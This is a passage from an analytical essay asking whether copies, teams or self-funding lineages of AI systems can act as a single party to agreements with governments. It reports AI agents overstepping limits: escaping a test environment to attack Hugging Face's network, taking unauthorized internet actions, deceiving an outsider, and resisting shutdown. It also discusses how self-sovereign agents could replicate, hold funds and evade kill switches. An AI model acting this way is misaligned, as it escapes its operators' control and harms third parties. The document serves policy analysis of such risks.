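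Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each word and reuses them later. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it had selected "rabbit" as the ending before it began the line. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, and he calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results carry much more than the transcript does.

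A persona could also be the actor. Developers train models to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can slip into another character. On one view, a conversation in which the assistant turns malicious has involved two minds, one after the other. On another, all conversations in which the same persona appears belong to a single mind.

Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to act as a conscious being. They asked it ten times who it was, and it answered "ghost in the machine" every time. When they edited the stored traces of that persona but left the text unchanged, the model called itself a language model all ten times. A persona therefore seems to depend on internal states as well as on the words exchanged, though the test was small, preliminary and limited to one model.

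Congdon objects that ascribing beliefs to an assistant is not very useful if a single prompt can turn it into a villain with the opposite beliefs. This is a practical problem for a government, because the instance that accepted its offer might still be running next month but, after a long and strange conversation with someone else, no longer act as though it had promised anything.

Threads and virtual instances also last only as long as a conversation. A user could reasonably be said to be talking to one, but they are poor candidates for a party to a treaty. A French ambassador's signature can bind France for decades after the ambassador retires. For a political actor made up of AI instances to keep such a commitment, something would have to connect thousands of conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the treaty.

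### Four tests for a single party

Four tests would help show whether many copies form one party: whether they have the same goals, share a memory, draw on resources under common control, and can make promises that bind one another.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter when counting agents. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them. They argue that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

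Copies of a model might have separate goals, or they might care about one another. Two instances with the same weights may each want to finish their own task, just as a climber who wants to reach a summit is not satisfied when a friend gets there. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin, because a dramatic warning might increase resistance whatever the model cares about.

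Shared memory is easier to arrange. The instance that accepted the government's offer could write the terms in a file that every other instance reads before starting work. Otherwise, an instance could break an agreement it didn't know existed. But instances that read the same file could still have different goals, just as rival ministries can when they read the same archive.

Common control of resources could hold a lineage of AI copies together. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe self-sustaining AI agents that use part of their income to start new copies of themselves. Such a lineage survives as long as new copies appear faster than existing ones can be removed. The paper's options for holding the money include a separate cryptocurrency wallet for each copy, one shared wallet, and a mixed arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part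 of any surplus into a common one. Copies with separate wallets resemble firms with the same founder. With a common wallet, whoever holds the key can cut off funds to a copy that breaks a promise. In the versions Qu and colleagues describe, the developer has access to the common wallet and so might be the one in control.

For a foreign ministry, the most important test is whether a candidate has the power to bind the rest. The other three tests partly serve to show whether anyone has that power. The table lists a judgment on each candidate.

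| Candidate | Shared goals | Shared memory | Common resources | Power to bind the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | As far as training fixed them | Only what training stored | No | No |
| One instance | Usually | Yes | Seldom | Only itself |
| Team | Often | Through messages and files | Sometimes | If one member has authority |
| Lineage | Likely, if copies inherit instructions | If copies pass on records | If they share a wallet | If later copies honor earlier promises |
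| Persona | Similar values | No | No | No |
| Company with its model | The company's | The company's records | Yes | Yes, while it controls the model |

The company is the strongest candidate for the actor as long as the AI is supervised, which is one more reason for governments to contact chief executives. It is a weaker candidate when the AI is rogue, because the cloud company could promise to shut down the instance that leaks cables but could not promise that the instance would behave until then.

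### What a promise by ten thousand copies is worth

Suppose the AI has 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the agreement during its term. If the copies decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 percent. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 99.9 percent.

| How the copies decide | Chance that all keep the agreement | Average number that break it |
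|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.005% | 10 |
| In 100 groups of 100, each deciding as one | 90.5% | 10 |
| All alike | 99.9% | 10 |

A government that wanted a promise that no copy would ever attack the power grid could not rely on the independent copies, even though each is very reliable. For a 99 percent chance that every copy complied, each could break the agreement only about once in a million times. The government would do much better with copies that decide alike, and could reasonably treat them as one party.

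But the average number of copies that break the agreement is ten in every row. When the copies decide alike, this average comes from a 0.1 percent chance that all 10,000 break it at once. The government should still prefer copies that decide alike if a single breach could black out a city. If each breach did little harm, it might prefer independent copies, because ten small breaches are more tolerable than even a slight risk that all the copies attack at once.

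Copies that decide independently could also become a more reliable party to an agreement by policing one another. If they stopped 99 percent of breaches in time, the chance of complete compliance would rise from 0.005 percent to about 90 percent. Similarly, a soldier who fires across the line during a ceasefire does not usually end it if his commander punishes him.

Copies of the same model often make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents chose between an option with room for six jobs and another with room for two. When all the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports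 a similar result for route choices. A shared warning shifted the agents' choices the same way and left the group worse off, although the agents had not communicated.

However, copies can make the same choice without deciding together. Independent choices by agents with the same strong leaning could explain the average loss in the first experiment. Such copies would all keep a promise only while they faced similar circumstances. If someone sent a few hundred of them a forged message saying that the government had broken its word, those copies might attack while the rest did nothing. A party that decides together would have some way to check the message and call those copies back.

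### How teams of copies behave

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of copies acts as a single copy would. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, who shared files but not their reasoning. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between meeting the detection target and staying within the cost limit.

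A single copy of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, favored safety much more than a team of nine copies did. The team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single copy's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 and 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing one copy was thus a poor way to predict how a team would behave, and results from one task did not carry over to the other.

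Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a lead coder who had authority to change anyone's work.

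These results count against treating the weights as the actor, because nine copies with the same weights and the same assignment produced a program that one copy working alone would probably have rejected. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied copies that work for different people. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, in 77 scenarios where several users shared a limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result and the single agent 64 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

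Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. An outsider would have had good reason to treat the members of a GPT or Qwen team as rivals, even though they all ran on the same model.

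A setting with personal assistants came closer to diplomacy, because one agent placed an order or made a booking that committed the whole group. One user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that made the commitment was sent this request in at least 94 percent of runs, but the request reached its context in time in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model, so the agent often committed the group without knowing about the request.

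Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with different remedies. When only a lead agent could place the order, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 47 percent of the reruns, hardly better than the 46 percent with no change. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, they honored it in 73 percent. A lead did help in the computing task, where the teams lacked someone to set priorities. An agent's authority to commit the group is therefore not enough if it doesn't know what the others have told it.

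The two studies show that a team can fail to act as one party even when nobody is trying to divide it, and that fairly simple rules can bring it closer to acting as one. Both used small teams on office tasks, and neither tested whether copies keep a promise to an outsider.

### Whether to blame the family or the instance

If some copies break an agreement, a government must decide which ones to punish. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball proposes that AI agents carry permanent identifiers, somewhat like Social Security numbers. Authorities could then freeze the assets of agents that commit crimes and let lawful agents, including those with no human owner, do business.

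One way to identify the actor is by model family. A crime by one ownerless instance could then get every other ownerless instance of that model blacklisted worldwide. Ball calls this a kind of collective punishment and thinks the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. He also sees an advantage. He expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies soon, and this rule would give them a reason to make their successors behave well.

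With 10,000 independent copies, the threshold for blacklisting matters. If one breach were enough, the family would almost certainly be blacklisted, and on average 9,990 copies that had kept the agreement would suffer for what ten others did. If blacklisting took more than 20 breaches, the chance of it would fall to about 0.2 percent. Collective punishment also deters only copies that care what happens to the others, like the second pair of twins. A criminal might provoke a few copies into breaking the law to ruin a competitor that relied on the same model.

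Ball's other option is to identify each instance separately. This spares the innocent copies, but the guilty one may be gone before anyone can punish it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a swarm of AI agents that improves a family's internet connection by breaking into a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. Even if the guilty instance were still running, blacklisting it would barely affect the other copies if they all shared the same goals and wallet.

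Arbel and colleagues propose identifying something in between, an "A-corp", which is a company that AI systems run and humans own. An AI could commit the company only by presenting the company's digital certificate, which the managing AI could give other AI systems limited permission to use. The company would own the money and computing power its AI systems need. Arbel and colleagues expect the managing AI to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since others might waste or steal these resources. Companies whose managing AI chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would come to act as single agents. Any penalties would come out of the company's assets, which every AI inside it would have an incentive to protect.

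This would give a government a party that could make a promise and lose something by breaking it. But the scheme requires identifiable human owners, and the self-sustaining AI has none. It could pay people to pose as owners and keep most of its money outside the registered company. The government would then do better to find out which instances hold the key to the common wallet and make its offer to them.

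It is unclear whether the governing AI's instances that run the payroll, the police dispatch and the central bank are one party or three. A neighboring state could test this before signing anything important. It could ask the central bank's instance for a small concession that only the police could deliver, such as reopening a border road, and see whether the road opened.

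## How much autonomy and control of resources AI systems have shown

The question of which copies of an AI system can bind the others matters to a government only if AI systems can act outside anyone's control and cover their own costs. AI agents acted outside their operators' control several times in 2026, but none is known to have supported itself for long without a human sponsor.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

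Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that keeps itself running without continuing human involvement. They define such an agent by four properties. Operational independence means it carries out tasks without a person supervising. Resource autonomy means it can obtain, manage and spend enough money and computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when its circumstances change.

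They arrange agents in four levels of increasing independence:

1. The agent uses software tools over many steps, but a sponsor pays for everything and can stop it by closing its accounts.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down no matter how much money it has.
3. The agent runs as a series of copies that can replace one another, so it survives the loss of any one host.
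4. The agent also revises its own methods and software well enough to keep going as markets and rules change.

This scale measures how much an AI depends on others, not whether it obeys them. The rogue AI that leaks cables is at level 1, as is the supervised AI, because someone else pays for the machines both run on. The self-sustaining AI is at level 3 or 4. The governing AI is hard to place because the treasury funds it, but it controls the treasury's spending.

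None of the four properties requires an agent to have aims of its own. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, such as earning money indefinitely, and change only how they pursue it. A charitable foundation also pursues a goal someone else chose, often someone who has since died, and people still treat its grants as its own acts. An agent whose developer had died or lost interest would be in a similar position.

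Its goal might also change. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call agents without a living owner "feral". They argue that, with nobody to correct these agents, the market would favor whatever behavior kept bringing in money, until the agents no longer followed their original instructions. Waltz thought competition puts the same pressure on firms. But the paper is speculative design, and its evidence of such drift comes from one small experiment. An agent whose only goal was to pay for its servers would also have no aims concerning states, at least until a government interfered with it.

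### How much an agent would have to earn

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income at least covers its running costs, including computation, tools, servers, payment fees and work wasted on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts 40 freelance jobs a week and earns $50 for each one the client accepts. Each attempt costs $10 in computation, and the agent also pays $100 a week for servers and fees. Its weekly costs are 40 × $10 + $100 = $500, so it breaks even if clients accept 10 of the 40 jobs, or 25 percent. The table shows how this percentage changes with pay and the cost of computation.

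| Pay per accepted job | Computation per attempt | Total weekly cost | Share of jobs clients must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | $500 | 25% |
| $50 | $1 | $140 | 7% |
| $20 | $10 | $500 | 62.5% |
| $20 | $1 | $140 | 17.5% |

Qu and colleagues report that the cost of running models is dropping rapidly, but in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects agents to compete for gig work until it pays little more than it costs to run them. He therefore suspects that many self-sovereign agents would turn to crime, which is sometimes more profitable.

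An agent that only breaks even on average needs savings to stay solvent. If it needs ten accepted jobs a week to cover its costs and averages ten, it will get fewer in about four weeks out of ten, and without savings it could not pay its bills in the first of those weeks. Bankruptcy might not be final, though. The agents that Hu and Fangting describe stop when their money runs out and start again if anyone tops up their accounts, even decades later.

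An agent can reach level 3 only if it makes new copies faster than others can remove the existing ones. This depends partly on income, because each copy has to earn enough to cover its own costs. If clients spend $50,000 a week on work these agents can do, and each copy costs $500 a week to run, the market can support at most 100 copies, however quickly they can multiply.

### Agents that acted without permission

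The best evidence of operational independence comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

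These figures come from outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But six days is a short time to study so many messages, and the investigators relied on OpenAI for access. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had not disclosed some matters.

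The agents cooperated for days without anyone directing them, which shows a great deal of operational independence. But like the agent in the Medicare breach, they seem to have pursued only their assigned task, using methods their operator would have forbidden.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). In 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

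These figures are more useful than a single dramatic incident because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. But they come from one exercise in which the agents' job was to break into computers. Agents that book travel or write reports might overstep much less often, or in different ways.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to calling these agents "rogue" because the word treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. The objection is fair if "rogue" implies rebellion, since the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. It is weaker if the word means only that an agent acted against its operator's wishes, as these agents did.

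### Why the Hugging Face agents were not sovereign

Ball uses the incident to distinguish rogue agents from sovereign ones, which people often confuse. The agents were rogue because they entered another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. A sovereign agent would have no owner, would pay for its own computing, and would not run in any single place where a person could unplug it. An agent could be sovereign without being rogue, for example if it earned money honestly by programming.

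The Hugging Face agents reached other people's networks, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, someone could have cut the power to those computers. Ball adds that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers, which would have been rational if they had been trying to survive a shutdown.

The agents did not try to escape permanently, but they didn't need to in order to pass a test. Their not trying is therefore only weak evidence that they would have failed, and is better evidence of their aims than of their abilities.

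In October, Sourbut (2026) similarly wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested abilities that a model would need to escape, dividing self-replication into 20 types of task. In 15 of them, the best model tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models struggled with identity checks and with keeping their copies running. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what current ones can do. But success at separate tasks does not show that a model could complete them all in sequence while a company was trying to stop it.

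### Holding money and earning it

AI agents can already hold money, for example on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so users don't have to trust a single operator with it. The paper *Sovereign Agents* (2026) explains that programs on a blockchain let agents hold assets and make payments without human intervention.

Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, went further. Hu and Fangting report that its agents had their own wallets and social media accounts, issued digital tokens to pay their running costs, and produced successor agents. Some agents survived in the market and others died out. The agents exploited quirks in the platform, and their outlooks diverged as they interacted with people on social media. Hu and Fangting cite this divergence as evidence that the goals of ownerless agents would drift. But the run ended after five generations, too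 few to show where such drift would lead.

Spore.fun shows that agents can receive income and spend it on their own upkeep. It is weaker evidence that they can earn a living, because people bought the tokens mostly in the hope that their price would rise, and such demand can vanish in a day. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually a novelty cryptocurrency, so a single platform could ruin them by changing its rules.

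The same doubt applies to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet whose holdings came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper. The holdings came from gifts and speculation rather than from work that clients needed, and the chatbot's human developer stayed involved.

Running a business is a better test of whether an agent can support itself financially. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. People had to restock the shelves, and the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked for them. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post, before the cost of running the agent.

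The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architecture. In 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. With that completion rate, the agent in the earlier example would earn $50 a week at the higher level of pay, well below the lowest total cost in the table.

That figure has become a poor guide because AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It also averages very different kinds of work. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need not be good at everything, since it could support itself in one narrow field or work only when work was profitable. An agent that took only the kinds of programming jobs it usually completes could have a much higher success rate than the index suggests.

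They also observe that few tests measure income and costs together. An agent might satisfy every client and still lose money if it spends more on computation than the clients pay. Until researchers follow agents' accounts over months, nobody can say with much confidence whether current agents could support themselves.

### Whether sovereign agents are already possible

Ball thinks that today's leading AI systems may already have the abilities that self-sovereignty requires, and is confident that they eventually will, probably soon. In autumn 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, reached much the same conclusion in *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, which shares its main title with the blockchain paper. CNAS's key judgment is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon", as quoted by Hermes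 (2026) in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a post on an AI agent's blog.

According to Hermes, CNAS distinguishes persistent agents, which pursue a fixed goal they can complete, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. Both operate outside human control. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) likewise contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop.

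Under CNAS's definition, a sovereign agent can at least keep its own model running and change its own goals. A more developed one can also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Qu and colleagues leave out the ability to change goals. Including it brings CNAS's definition closer to that of an actor, because an agent that replaced its developer's goal would be pursuing an aim that was no longer just the developer's.

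Hermes also rated itself against this list. It runs unattended and, by its own account, had recently edited its job description, but someone else owns the server and pays for the electricity. It would therefore be at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale.

CNAS's judgment is difficult to test because CNAS doesn't give a date for "soon". In the incidents that Hermes takes from the report, agents pursued limited goals in narrow episodes, so the incidents are better evidence that agents can escape supervision than that they can operate independently. Hermes praises the report's recommendations but thinks its description of the threat goes further than the evidence supports.

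Other objections are that developers have little reason to build an agent they cannot control, and that cloud companies and governments could block such an agent. Qu and colleagues reply that an independent agent could be more profitable for its developer because no single platform could close it down, and that some people would release one as an experiment. Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to do that. Qu and colleagues also argue that central control can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

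These replies make it likely that somebody will try, but they don't show that the agent would last. If cloud companies found and removed it within a week, it would not perform the significant and continuing functions that Russett and Starr's test requires of an international actor.

### Dependence on chips, power and people

Most software costs almost nothing to run once written, but a large AI model needs a lot of computation, which takes chips, electricity and cooling. Ball calls this need for computation the only intrinsic limit on how far self-sovereign agents could multiply, because any other limit would have to come from human institutions.

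For the purposes of actorhood, an AI controls a resource when others cannot take it away at will. Money in a wallet that nobody else can open may meet this standard, but the AI can use the money only if others accept it. Hu and Fangting note that even where nobody can stop an agent directly, websites can refuse to deal with it, and the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze its funds.

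A government can also cut off access to the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In practice, this disabled both models for every customer. An agent that depended on Anthropic's service to run either model would have stopped, however much money it had saved. An AI with its own copy of the weights would have avoided this, but it would still have needed machines to run on.

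Governments that wanted to stop a self-sustaining AI quickly would do better to target its electricity and leases than its supply of chips. A power cut stops a data center as soon as its batteries and generators run out, and a landlord might take days or weeks to end a lease. An embargo on new chips would take years to have its full effect, because the old ones would keep working.

An AI would also need people to run power stations, repair cables and replace broken machines. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Hiring this way makes an AI less dependent on any one worker, but it would still need human labor until robots could do the same work. The workers would have leverage over the AI only if they knew which customer was the AI.

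Like Abkhazia, an AI could depend on others and still be an actor. Its dependence matters less than how many suppliers would have to act together to stop it. The Hugging Face agents depended on OpenAI alone for their computing. The self-sustaining AI would rent space and buy electricity from suppliers in a dozen countries, and most of those suppliers would not know that they shared a customer. The governing AI might have the most secure supply of electricity, because it would employ the people who run the power stations, but it would still have to buy its advanced chips abroad.
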